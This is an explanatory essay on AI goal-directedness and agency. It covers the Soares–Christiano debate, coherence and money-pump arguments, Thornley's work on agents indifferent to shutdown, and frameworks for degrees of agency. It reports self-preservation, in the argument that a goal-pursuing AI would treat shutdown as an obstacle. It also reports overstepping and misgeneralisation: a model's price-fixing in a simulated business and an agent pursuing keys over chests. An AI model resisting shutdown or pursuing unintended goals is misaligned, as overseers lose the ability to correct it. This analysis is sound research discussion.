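On the social account of agency, someone who orders a cake a week in advance picked up the practice from other people and need not be using a model of the future. It is hard to see how the brain could have learned to order ahead from the reward alone, because the cake arrives a week after the order. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. People copy those who succeed, so useful patterns spread, and behaviour comes to look as if each person had planned it. Even a startup founder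 may be playing a role that comes with its own habits, such as working hard, asking for help and telling a story about a goal.

The evidence for the social account is mostly introspection. The account also seems to conflict with the experiments in which people stopped responding once a reward lost its value, and in which extra practice failed to turn their actions into habits. But those tasks were short, and the account is compatible with people dealing flexibly with their immediate surroundings. It concerns long-term plans, which the experiments did not test.

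Agre and Chapman take a more moderate position. They think people do use plans, but treat them more like directions from a friend than like a computer program. Someone going to the kitchen for a pen may find the door closed, or notice another pen on a desk outside. A sensible person can adjust to either discovery without making a new plan.

If the social account is right, a reflexive system can still be capable, since people with such collections of patterns have founded companies and run governments. A language model trained on human writing could learn many of the same patterns, including those for long projects, and might then pursue goals about as well as people do.

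In *Beware over use of the agent model*, Flint (2021) questions the habit of describing people and machines as agents. In the agent model, an agent and its environment are fundamentally separate. Flint considers this a useful abstraction, but he worries that people who use only one model cannot tell which features belong to the world and which belong to the model. He compares them to someone who has modelled a refrigerator so successfully as an ideal heat pump that they forget real refrigerators are different. In a later comment, he warns that designers who think people are agents deep down may build AI systems to match. The agent model would then describe those systems accurately, even though it describes people only roughly.

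His companion essay, *Pitfalls of the agent model* (2021), criticises the assumption that an AI system must follow a fixed policy. That criticism applies to the reflex machine as much as to the maximiser, because Grace's table is also a fixed policy. A language model in a scaffold fits this description less well, since the notes and files it writes help trigger its later actions.

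## The case that capable AI systems will be strongly goal-directed

Grace's tidying machine copes with an ordinary house, but it cannot look for a new method when the house changes. This weakness matters more in long tasks, because the longer a task lasts, the more likely something unforeseen will go wrong. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) argues from this that AI systems capable of long tasks will tend to be goal-directed. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. He was answering people who thought language models had turned out not to want much, and who asked when those who had predicted agents would change their minds.

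Soares replied that the AI systems of 2023 did badly at long tasks, such as novel engineering projects or writing a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing, and showed little behaviour that looked like desire. He considered these more or less the same fact and expected them to change together.

### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

Soares says a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, which makes wanting a matter of degree. A chess program that wins however its opponent moves wants checkmate in this sense, at least on the board. Soares also adapts an example from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out the oranges someone had put in it, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, Soares thinks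 we might start talking about it as though it had goals, whatever the mechanism inside.

A long task succeeds only if the world ends up in one of a few states, and surprises keep pushing the work off course. A system that drifts toward a different target after each surprise will rarely finish, so one that finishes reliably must keep returning to the same target. It also needs a high success rate at each obstacle. If a project has 20 serious obstacles and fails unless the system gets past all of them, a system that gets past each one 90 per cent of the time will finish 0.9²⁰ of such projects, or about 12 per cent. At 99 per cent per obstacle, it will finish about 82 per cent.

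A system can't avoid this by working everything out in advance. Soares had earlier given the example of a biologist whose written plan covers every possible result of every experiment. With six experiments and ten possible results for each, the plan has a million branches, and the biologist would have to work out what each result meant, including those that never happen. Running one experiment, looking at the result and thinking again takes far less work.

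Wanting in the behaviourist sense doesn't depend on what is inside the system, so a sufficiently large table of reflexes could also want things in this sense. Soares infers mechanism from behaviour mostly by intuition. He finds it hard to imagine a system that makes long-term plans and sticks to them but contains no strong optimisation. Theorems about world models address that inference more directly.

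He also appeals to the example of humans, who keep finding new ways to eat well even after hunting a prey animal to extinction. He thinks it is no accident that evolution produced creatures with such goals. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler (2026) warns against reasoning from creatures to machines. Every intelligence we have met arose through biological evolution, so we expect any intelligent system to pursue its own goals, preserve itself and resist constraints, an expectation Drexler calls the "creature frame". Drexler's warning weakens the human example but not the argument from the arithmetic of obstacles, which doesn't depend on biology.

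Soares also claims, with less argument, that a system need not want what its developers trained it to achieve. Early humans behaved as if they wanted to leave as many descendants as possible, but birth control revealed that they had wanted other things, such as good meals and admiring friends, which used to lead to descendants. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a small artificial case in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to pursue keys for their own sake. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

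Soares concludes that a system that excels at removing obstacles, and that wants something its developers didn't intend, will treat their attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. This goes well beyond the claim about long tasks. Thorstad observes that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. A critical review posted under Soares's essay similarly suggests that an AI system could want both to finish a task and to act with integrity, with integrity prevailing when the two conflict. So even if long tasks require persistence, whether a persistent system would resist its owners depends on what else it cares about.

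### Whether the model or the whole system does the wanting

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, objected to the argument in an online discussion of the essay. If a system gives good answers when asked which action would do most to bring about X, this shows that it knows which actions lead to which results, but not that it wants X. One could test this by asking the same system how to bring about Y. If it answers just as well, its user can change what it pursues by changing the prompt.

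Christiano argued that the case for AI risk depends on people being unable to control or test what an AI system wants. He noted that language model agents could already adapt to obstacles in 2023. If wanting means only that, they already wanted things, and Soares was wrong to say they showed little wanting. Christiano accused Soares of switching between a weak sense of wanting, which long tasks require, and a strong sense, which would make a system dangerous.

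Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, added that the biologist's million branches are no obstacle to this kind of system, since the user can ask again after each result. He imagined training an AI system for a six-month project by having a person rate each hour of its work on how well it seemed to serve the project. The system might then aim only for a high rating in the current hour, like an employee who does what the manager asks and leaves the long-term aims to them. Greenblatt left open whether this would work as well as training on the final result.

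The reply was to consider the model and its scaffold together. The model alone may show no goal, but the complete system, with its prompt, memory and tools, keeps returning to a target and working around obstacles. For example, an agent might repair a program on Monday and, with one line of its prompt changed, look for ways to break the same program on Tuesday. The system pursues a goal on both days, even though the model inside it need not have any goal for the program.

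Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, defended Soares by arguing that the essay's title mentions only wanting, not hidden or uncontrollable wanting. He considered it a separate question whether people will be able to see and change what future systems want. Christiano replied that it would then be clearer to say that language model agents already want things, and that this will become more worrying as they become more competent. Kokotajlo answered that he usually put it almost exactly that way.

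By the end, they disagreed less than it had first seemed. Christiano still rejected Soares's statement that success at long tasks without more wanting would be "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise", and he thought long tasks were the wrong thing to focus on. In his view, a system that earns high reward across many contexts is likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it, and this becomes more likely as models become more competent. This prediction is about the trained model itself, so in one respect it is more worrying than Soares's argument.

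### The restatement of 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's online *Resources for Chapter 3* claims that building AI systems that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to cause them to want things. As before, wanting means reliably steering the world toward certain outcomes, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether feelings accompany it.

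The book puts more weight on training. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* explains how training Sable, a fictional AI in the book, to be effective gave it tendencies to seek knowledge and skill, probe the boundaries of every problem, and never waste a scarce resource. These are habits that help with almost any task, not final goals, so training on many tasks could strengthen all of them even if each task had a different aim.

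Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a tidy maximiser to result. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another of the book's online supplements, describes a "messy steering function refined from shallow heuristics". The reflex view also starts with a collection of heuristics, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that enough training will make the collection steer persistently toward something.

*The Road to Wanting* finds the simplest "wantlike" behaviour in amoebas and thermostats, though not in rocks. Including such simple systems makes the claim about capable AI easier to accept but less informative. If a thermostat has a little of this quality, learning that a capable AI system has it too tells us nothing unless we also know how much the system has and what it steers toward.

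In *Computers Don't Want*, computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2025) rejects the idea that computers want things. He points out that a computer only follows its instructions. Very simple instructions can produce behaviour too complex for anyone to predict, but he thinks we shouldn't mistake our failure to understand an algorithm for evidence that it has desires. If an AI system seems to pursue goals, he attributes this to its training rather than to independent agency.

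Yudkowsky and Soares could agree with nearly all of this, because they too say the behaviour comes from training and make no claim about inner desires. A blender that fetched its own apples would still be following instructions. Fortnow's objection is more effective against readers who go from "behaves as though it wants" to imagining a creature with interests of its own. But if training can produce systems that keep pursuing goals despite obstacles, the practical problem remains, whatever we call that behaviour.

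### What has happened since 2023

Soares predicted that AI systems would start to succeed at long tasks and to want things at about the same time. AI agents now finish much longer tasks than they did in 2023, partly by noticing failures and trying something else. His prediction has held up, but it was fairly safe. He counted getting past obstacles as part of wanting, and he called the connection between wanting and success at long tasks almost tautological.

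Claude's price-fixing in the simulated business that Marks and colleagues describe looks like the behaviour Soares warned about, but it fits Christiano's account just as well, since the goal of maximising profits came from the prompt. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to give the model many conflicting goals and look for something it pursued under all of them.

In the 2023 discussion, Greenblatt argued that people engineered the goal pursuit of language model agents by hand, in prompts and scaffolds they understood, and could read the agents' intermediate goals in the chain of thought. He said this would no longer hold if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning, and another participant replied that the gains from such training would be too tempting for developers to resist. Greenblatt's reassurance is weaker now that reasoning models owe much of their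 skill to reinforcement learning. Developers can no longer rule out hidden goals on the grounds that people wrote the goal-seeking parts, though this doesn't show that the models have such goals.

Christiano had also asked for an example of a task that AI systems would not be able to do until they wanted things. The closest thing to an answer was a test Soares had proposed elsewhere. Researchers would train a model only on text from before 1991, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it reinvented the main ideas people have had since. Soares did not expect the next generation of models to pass. But passing would mostly show original thinking, and Soares admitted the test was only loosely related to the ability in question. So the two sides never agreed on a result that would count against either view.

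### How to pump money out of an inconsistent agent

A persistent system need not maximise anything. Grace gives the example of two people, one of whom wants all things to be red and the other all things to be cubes. Both could get what they want if everything were a red cube, but if they are maximisers and either project might fail for lack of energy, they will fight over the energy. A machine that merely tends to paint things red has no such reason to compete for energy. Coherence arguments, which Steve Omohundro and later Yudkowsky applied to AI, try to show that capable systems will move toward maximising.

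The simplest version uses the agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples. Suppose it has a pear and £10, and will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one it likes better. A trader offers it a banana for the pear and a penny, then an apple for the banana and a penny, then the original pear for the apple and a penny. After one round of trades the agent has the same pear and £9.97. After 333 rounds it has the pear and one penny. It then trades both for a banana, spending the last of its £10 to end up with a banana instead of a pear.

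A utility function for this agent would have to satisfy

U(apple) > U(banana) > U(pear) > U(apple),

which makes an apple worth more than itself. An agent whose choices do fit a utility function over fruit and money can't lose money this way, because each swap it pays for must raise its total utility, and a lap that ends with the same fruit and less money can't do that.

This pump only works on a short-sighted agent. Suppose the agent knows that it will get three offers and that refusing one ends the trading. It can see that if it accepts the second offer, it will also accept the third and end up with a pear, 3p poorer. It would rather keep the banana it bought for 1p in the first trade, so it refuses the second offer. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps for agents that look ahead, but the example shows that cyclic preferences aren't ruinous in every setting. To be exploited,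 the agent also has to meet someone who makes the right offers in the right order.

Similar arguments cover choices between gambles. Together they are supposed to show that an agent which doesn't maximise expected utility will accept some series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. A capable system, or its developers, would notice such losses and have a reason to correct the preferences that caused them, so over time the system should come to resemble a maximiser.

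### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives three counterexamples: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of actions, one for every possible history. None seems to pursue a goal, yet all three fit the description of an expected-utility maximiser, and there is no particular way to exploit them. Shah sees no reason why such agents could not in principle be intelligent.

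For any behaviour, one can construct a utility function that the behaviour maximises. Grace (2021) illustrates this in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay for AI Impacts, with a creature twitching on the ground. The utility function assigns 1 to every course of events in which the creature does exactly what it in fact does in each situation, and 0 to every other. The creature's twitching then scores 1 for certain, and no alternative can score higher, so it maximises expected utility.

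The recipe also works for the fruit trader. If we assign the value 1 to going round the circle until the money is gone, the trader is perfectly consistent. Its behaviour is a loss only if we assume that it cares about the fruit and money it ends up with, and not about the sequence of its trades. The money pump therefore starts from an agent that already cares about outcomes of a familiar kind, which is much of what the argument was supposed to establish.

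Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to make the connection is to compare how much each robot's utility function has to specify. The mapping robot's function consists of three numbers, which, together with its map and what it detects, predict what it will do at obstacles nobody has tried yet. The twitching robot's function has to list every twitch, so it is no more useful for prediction than a recording of the robot.

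Shah later made the narrower claim that coherence arguments do not imply AI risk without assumptions about the world or about which utility functions a system might have. Still, any system that cares about scarce things such as money, time or energy has a reason to stop wasting them. Grace (2021) argues against Shah that coherence arguments imply some force toward goal-directed behaviour, and that seems right for systems of this kind.

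### Agents with missing preferences

Philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that the theorems cited in coherence arguments do not prove what people claim they do. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. It does not prove that an agent that violates a condition will lose anything. That takes a separate argument for each condition, and Thornley found the argument especially weak for completeness, the condition that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal.

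Suppose an agent prefers an apple plus a penny to an apple alone, but has no preference between a banana and either of them. The banana can't be equal in value to both, because then they would have to be equal to each other. So the agent's preferences are incomplete, and no utility function captures them. The agent also looks easy to exploit, because it might swap its apple and penny for the banana, then swap the banana for the apple alone, losing the penny.

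But the agent can protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. It may still take the banana, but it will then refuse the plain apple, because it gave up an apple plus a penny. The agent therefore never ends up with something worse than what it could have had, and it doesn't have to fill the gap in its preferences. However, it must remember the options it has turned down, and each one may restrict what it can accept later.

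This objection defeats the last step in the argument, from "avoids certain losses" to "maximises a utility function". It doesn't defend cyclic preferences, which Thornley's agent doesn't have. The objection could matter in practice. In later work, Thornley looks for a way to train agents that lack a preference about when people shut them down. He says two theorems make this difficult, because under innocuous-seeming conditions agents will rarely lack such a preference. A designer would have to find an acceptable way to violate one of the conditions.

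### Repairs that leave the fault in place

Even a system with a reason to become coherent might fail to. Grace imagines one that prefers apples to bananas, considers bananas and oranges equal, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It detects that it directly prefers oranges to pears, but that its other preferences imply the reverse. To resolve the conflict, it lowers the value it assigns to oranges to match pears. It now prefers bananas to oranges, and its preferences still form a cycle.

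A trader who charges a penny for each improvement, and swaps equally good fruits for free, would collect the same amount as before:

| Swap | Price before the repair | Price after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Apple to pear | 1p | 1p |
| Pear to orange | 1p | free |
| Orange to banana | free | 1p |
| Banana to apple | 1p | 1p |
| **One lap** | **3p** | **3p** |

If the system had instead reversed its preference for pears over apples, all four fruits would have been in a consistent order. But it was comparing oranges and pears, and nothing in that comparison showed that it should change a preference about apples. Grace suspects, but does not know, that failed repairs like this are rarer than successful ones. She is also unsure whether the example is a good model of real systems.

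One reply is that a superintelligent system could modify itself many times in quick succession. It might go in circles for a while, but a system that never stopped would hardly be intelligent. It would presumably stop once it could find no more inconsistencies, and people, being less intelligent, could then find none either. This is plausible for a system that can inspect and rewrite its own preferences. However, such a system stops when it no longer finds faults worth fixing, so it may keep faults that rarely harm it.

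Grace accepts that there is some pressure toward coherence but argues that its strength is an empirical question. Abstract arguments do not establish how quickly a given system becomes more coherent, or how much goal-directedness it would take to cause a disaster. If nobody ever observed an incoherent AI system making itself more coherent, that would suggest the pressure is weak. If people make most of the changes, they will remove the inconsistencies that cause them problems and may leave the rest alone.

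## The case that agency comes in degrees

An AI system whose owners repaired only its most damaging inconsistencies would fall between a table of reflexes and a maximiser. Grace puts such systems on a spectrum that begins with a thermostat. Next comes a thermostat with a better algorithm for adjusting the heat, then one that also controls the windows, so it can close them in January instead of running the boiler all night. At the far end is a system that takes every well-priced opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, including upgrading the house, buying research, influencing its owner's culture and building a vast mining empire.

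Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pushes toward a goal without maximising a utility function. Because exact maximisation is intractable, every goal-pursuing system that exists is a pseudo-agent, including every person. A maximiser whose goal is a warm room has a reason to take any action that makes the room more likely to be warm. A pseudo-agent may warm the room in most ordinary circumstances but still pass up an effective way to do it, because nothing forces it to judge all its options by one standard. Grace says such consistency is part of the definition of maximising, "not a law of physical systems".

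A weak pseudo-agent is less like a maximiser than a human is. It makes some outcome much more likely, but it may never look for new ways to bring the outcome about or change itself to pursue it more consistently. The tidying machine is one example, and Grace thinks there may be a great many more. She suspects that humans are not very far along the spectrum towards maximisers either, but are far enough along it to be alarming.

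### Four floors, four stages and six levels

Grace's spectrum has clear ends but leaves mostly open what a system gains between them. Several writers have tried to describe those gains as a series of levels. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, describes a tower with four floors, which he calls "outrageously oversimplified".

Darwinian creatures are at the lowest level. Their behaviour is fixed at birth, and natural selection tends to eliminate those whose behaviour works poorly. A purely Darwinian wasp would keep inspecting her burrow as long as the experimenter kept moving the cricket. Only her descendants could do better, if a mutation produced a wasp that pulled the cricket straight in and that wasp left more offspring.

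Skinnerian creatures, which Dennett names after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try different actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards, so they aren't stuck for life with a bad routine. If a Skinnerian wasp happened to pull the cricket straight in and it worked, she would do so sooner the next time.

A creature that learns by trial and error may die from an early error. Popperian creatures avoid this by testing actions in an inner model of the world, which, in the philosopher Karl Popper's phrase, "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". A Popperian wasp could predict that the cricket would move again if she left it outside, and drag it in without having tried that before. In the terms used for the cleaning robots, she would have a world model and plan with it.

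Gregorian creatures, at the top, also think with tools that others have made, above all words. Dennett takes the idea from the psychologist Richard Gregory, who observed that a pair of scissors is a product of intelligence and also makes its user more capable. Gregorian creatures can learn what others have discovered, so a wasp of this kind could hear about the solution from a wasp in the colony where Fabre's trick failed.

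Real wasps are hard to place even on a tower this simple. The Peckhams' wasp gave up the inspection after a few removals, which looks Skinnerian. But Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, counts a change in behavior as trial-and-error learning only if it affects how the animal responds the next time, and the Peckhams' wasp did not give up any sooner on later days. A review of invertebrate learning that Godfrey-Smith draws on lists this kind of learning in bees, crabs and crickets, but not in wasps. If the list is right, crickets belong one floor above wasps. The list may be wrong, because an experiment can fail to find learning if it uses the wrong stimuli, and negative results are hard to publish.

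An animal may also be on different floors for different tasks. Dennett contrasts a weaverbird with a child who copies its nest step by step. The bird apparently relies on special-purpose routines, each with only the information needed for its part of the job, while the child knows what the whole job is for and can improvise. The two would look the same on film, so Dennett recommends changing the circumstances, as the cricket test does. When a researcher played recordings of running water to beavers, the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. Dennett also says that once a brain handles a problem with narrow routines, evolution can't easily rebuild them and has to add a new layer of control on top, much as Brooks did with his robot.

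The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues in *The Evolution of Agency* that fixed behaviours can't prepare an organism for everything it might encounter, so some organisms evolved as feedback control systems. These organisms pursue a goal, decide how to reach it in the present situation and monitor whether their actions are working. According to emptywheel's *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution*, Tomasello uses living animals to represent the stages of agency. The worm *C. elegans* has no agency, and lizards, squirrels, great apes and humans have successively more.

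According to Econlib's *Cooperation Requires Large Brains*, a review of Tomasello's book, early vertebrates could set goals instead of only reacting, small mammals could also change their strategy for reaching a goal, ancient apes could predict what other animals would do, and humans could pursue a goal together. Tomasello traces human ancestry, which doesn't include insects, but the wasp's problem still shows what each stage would add. A wasp with a goal would try to get the cricket into the burrow regardless of what she had last seen. If she could also change strategy, she would stop inspecting the burrow when that kept failing. An ape-like wasp would expect the experimenter to interfere again. Two human-like wasps could solve the problem immediately by having one hold the cricket while the other inspected the burrow.

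In *Why agents are powerful*, Kokotajlo (2022) relies on a six-level ladder of algorithms inspired by Dennett's work. The first two levels match Dennett's Darwinian and Skinnerian creatures.

- Level 3 copies what worked for others in similar situations. A wasp at this level could skip her own trials, but she would be stuck if no neighbour had ever dealt with an experimenter.
- Level 4 imagines the results of several plans and picks the best, so it can cope where there is nobody to copy.
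- Level 5 learns from experience how to think, including how many plans to compare and for how long. This saves it from planning everything. Someone may need to think about how to brush their teeth the first few times, and afterwards can do it on autopilot.
- Level 6 improves its thinking by copying other people's methods or by predicting which method will work better. It doesn't have to find out by trial and error that a way of thinking is bad.

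Kokotajlo considers putting the start of agency at Level 4, where planning and learning reinforce each other because good plans bring in data and resources that lead to better plans. But he notes that an imitator at Level 3 can behave remarkably like a planner as long as it has good examples to follow. This is a serious complication for language models, because pre-training gives them an enormous number of human examples, so we can't tell which level they are on from sensible behaviour on a familiar kind of task. Kokotajlo ultimately prefers a broader idea, in which planners are one especially powerful case of a process that uses resources such as data, money or political power to acquire more of them.

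He also predicts that if developers keep selecting for systems that learn faster and score higher in more varied environments, they will climb the ladder until they get agents, and that avoiding this would take "something clever and costly". His main support is an analogy with transport, where a vehicle that moves itself usually beats a series of conveyor belts. He admits that he has offered no proof or decisive study, and the ladder does not provide one either. It orders algorithms by how general they are, but the higher levels also need more computation, and whether the extra generality is worth it depends on the job.

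### Why one ladder is not enough

Godfrey-Smith accepts that the lower part of Dennett's tower has an order. He adds a floor between the Darwinian and Skinnerian creatures, for animals that learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. Such an animal need not notice whether its own actions turn out well. Wasps can learn this way, and so can *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. As far as anyone has shown, every animal that learns from the results of its actions can also learn that one event predicts another, but many animals that learn such predictions can't learn from results.

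Above that point, abilities no longer build on one another in a single order. Bees can learn to choose the larger of two objects and apply the rule to sizes they have never seen. They also seem to map their surroundings and copy one another, but they may have no rich understanding of causes. An animal that sees the wind shake fruit from a branch might learn to look for fruit on windy days. Realising that it could shake the branch itself takes a different ability. New Caledonian crows failed an experiment based on this idea, which two-year-old children passed. Red-footed tortoises and stingrays can imitate, even though they have no notable social lives. Godfrey-Smith therefore depicts a tower that becomes a network higher up, with paths that split and sometimes rejoin.

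Godfrey-Smith thinks real planning draws on one or more of these abilities, and that Dennett sometimes requires too little for it. In places Dennett counts as Popperian any creature that uses information from its surroundings to filter its first attempts, which would include fish. Godfrey-Smith replies that even Pavlovian learning can do that. A Popperian creature must assess the consequences of an action internally. People do this, but Godfrey-Smith considers it unclear whether any other animal does.

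A new ability does not always leave its owners better off, either. Godfrey-Smith describes a model by Alan Rogers in which the environment occasionally changes and each animal loses some fitness by learning through trial and error. A mutant that copies its neighbours gets the right behaviour without that loss, so copiers spread. As they become common, they increasingly copy one another and pick up outdated behaviour. The proportions of copiers and learners settle where both do equally well. Since the learners do exactly as well as they did before, the population as a whole has gained nothing from imitation.

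Grace has a similar doubt about her own spectrum. A system's tendency to modify itself toward greater coherence may be quite separate from how consistently it evaluates its options now, and she worries that calling both "more agentic" hides the difference. One response is to replace the ladder with a list of traits, each of which can be strong or weak. A list that AI safety researchers have used has six:

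- self-awareness, or understanding that it is part of the world and affects it
- planning, or considering a wide range of action sequences, including long ones
- consequentialism, or judging plans by their outcomes
- scale, or caring about effects that are distant in space or time
- coherence, or being internally united behind one plan
- flexibility, or changing the plan as circumstances change

A system can have a lot of one trait and very little of another. An AI trained on physics might model the world in great detail and leave itself out of the model. A satellite navigator judges outcomes to a limited extent, since it reroutes drivers around congestion, but has only traces of the other traits. A system that made one excellent plan but never revised it might still behave sphexishly and fail the cricket test.

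In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes agency along five dimensions. A system has minimal goal-directedness if it seeks or restores some state in many situations, and a higher degree if it compares the expected value of its actions. Dung suggests testing for the higher degree with outcome devaluation, a method psychologists used on rats. Autonomy means starting and continuing to act without intervention, and a system has more of it if it relies more on learning and less on what its designer built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help. Planning requires a learned sensitivity to the fact that one outcome can help the system reach another. Intentionality means acting for reasons, which Dung thinks a system can do if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

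Three machines have roughly the following profiles on these dimensions. The chess engine learned by playing against itself, like Google DeepMind's AlphaZero.

| | Thermostat | Chess engine | Coding agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal-directedness** | Minimal: restores one temperature | High, but only on the board | Keeps working toward a goal someone gave it; how it selects actions is disputed |
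| **Autonomy** | Acts unprompted but learns nothing | Taught itself to play; waits for a game | Needs a task, then works alone for as long as its user allows |
| **Efficacy** | Heats a real room | Affects only a game | Edits files and runs programs |
| **Planning** | None | Many moves ahead | Makes and revises plans across a project |
| **Intentionality** | None | None apparent | Disputed: gives reasons, which may not be what drives its actions |

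Dung allows the flat statement that system A has higher agency than system B, but only on a strict condition. If *a* and *b* are the two systems' scores, then

*aᵢ* ≥ *bᵢ* on every dimension *i*, and *aᵢ* > *bᵢ* on at least one.

The chess engine plans far better than the thermostat, but the thermostat heats a real room, so neither has higher agency. Even the coding agent may not have higher agency than the thermostat, because Dung counts acting in a virtual environment for less than acting in the physical world. Most people would find that result odd. They could avoid it by giving some dimensions more weight, but Dung supplies no weights, so they would have to justify their own.

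The condition becomes harder to meet as the list grows. If two systems' scores on five dimensions were unrelated and never tied, the chance that one system beat the other on all five would be 2 × (½)⁵, or 1 in 16. Chai and Railton list seven capacities, including learning and forming expectations, which would lower the chance to 1 in 64. Real abilities often go together, so the true chance is higher, but many pairs will still have no overall order.

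### Goals, plans and actions in separate places

A profile assumes that each system has all its abilities in one place. Another proposal splits an agent into four components: goals, situational awareness, the capacity to plan and the capacity to act. Someone who wants a cup of tea has a goal, knows where the kettle is, plans to go downstairs and put it on, and has the hands and legs to do it. These components are hard to separate within a person, but people often separate them in other settings. A doctor treating a patient in a coma tries to follow the patient's wishes and supplies the other three components. A company's goal may be to maximise shareholder value, while its board makes the plans.

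The mapping robot could be split in the same way, with its utility function on the owner's phone, its map and planner on a server, and its wheels in the flat. Each component could have a very low agency profile even though the whole system keeps working until the kitchen is clean. A language model agent is already partly split like this. The prompt contains the goal, the model does much of the planning, and the tools carry out the actions.

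A planner with no goals of its own would be appealing for safety. People can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to rob it, and Christiano argued that AI systems could likewise plan for an aim without having it. But supporters of the proposal concede that developers may find it hard to build a strong general planner without also giving it aims that distort its plans. They present the scheme as a description of possible designs, not a forecast of which ones will be easy to build or useful.

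The components may also depend on one another more than the scheme suggests. Which facts are worth knowing depends on the goal, and a good planner will often plan to find out more. A planner, a map and a goal from three different sources would therefore probably work less well than components that had developed together.

### Whether "agency" names one thing

Accounts differ on where agency begins. Tomasello doesn't consider *C. elegans* an agent, while Dung attributes minimal agency to all living things, including bacteria. Grace's spectrum starts with a thermostat, but *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) excludes thermostats because it holds that agency begins only when a system organises its actions around an aim.

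Philosophers call a category a natural kind if it reflects a division in the world itself. Gold is a standard example. Weeds are not a natural kind, because whether a plant is a weed depends on what the gardener wants. If agency is a natural kind, at least some of these accounts must be wrong about where it begins. If not, they may differ only because they serve different purposes.

Chai and Railton lean toward the first view. They call their seven capacities a "functional kind" because together they let a system pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances. They would even give a sponge larva some claim to be an agent. It has only the precursor of a nervous system, but it swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. A current might carry a grain of sand along the same path, but the larva uses its own resources to reach the reef.

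Critics reply that "agency" is a convenient summary of other facts about how a system makes decisions. They compare it to personal identity, which the philosopher Derek Parfit thought consists only of connections between a person's earlier and later states. The summary works well among humans, who are alike in most of the relevant ways, but it could mislead people about AI systems. The critics particularly object to treating the utility maximiser as the real agent and every other system as a defective version of it. Grace's word "pseudo-agent" can be read that way, although she uses it to argue that a system can fall well short of maximising and still be useful.

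This argument may prove too much, since one could say the same of species or temperature. On a looser view, any category that is useful enough in scientific explanation is a natural kind, and agency may qualify. One of the critics has conceded that what counts as a clear boundary also depends partly on people's interests. Dung's account is compatible with either position, because he defends his dimensions as useful and leaves open whether they are useful because they capture what agency really is.

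The practical question is whether these abilities come as a bundle, because if they do, finding one in an AI system is evidence of the others. In animals they seem to be partly bundled, since the simpler forms of learning are nested while the more advanced abilities are scattered across species. Chess engines plan very well but have no concerns beyond the game, which suggests that machines can separate abilities that go together in people.

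A claim that one system is "more agentic" than another needs to specify in what respect. Suppose a coding agent often stops to ask its user what a request means. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* counts asking for clarification as potentially highly agentic, because it can keep the agent's work within what it is permitted to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy by how far developers design an agent to act without its user, whose role can range from operator to observer. The coding agent is less autonomous by that definition if it depends more on asking.

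Developers can change how much autonomy an agent has without changing its capabilities. If they let a coding agent run commands without approval, it gains autonomy, but its plans don't necessarily become longer or its preferences more consistent. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) similarly separates independent operation from the rigidity of an agent's preferences and the persistence of its goals, and treats all three as distinct from intelligence. For example, an agent could work unsupervised for a week and still drop the project as soon as its user told it to.

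## How goal-directedness is measured

Most attempts to measure goal-directedness start from Dennett's intentional stance, a strategy for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent. The observer guesses what the system believes and wants, then predicts that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, in which the observer predicts behaviour from physical laws and the system's physical make-up. In his view, we are justified in saying that a system has goals to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

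*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives examples of three of Dennett's kinds of case. Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, which a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

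Used in this way, AlphaGo's network is a reactive agent, but the intentional stance still works on it. Measures based on this stance therefore detect behaviour that fits a goal, whatever produces it. They are closer to measuring what Soares calls wanting in the behaviourist sense than to testing for planning.

As Grace points out, any behaviour fits some utility function. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) notes that even a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. A useful measure of goal-directedness therefore has to compare the goal with some other explanation of the same behaviour.

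### Agents against devices

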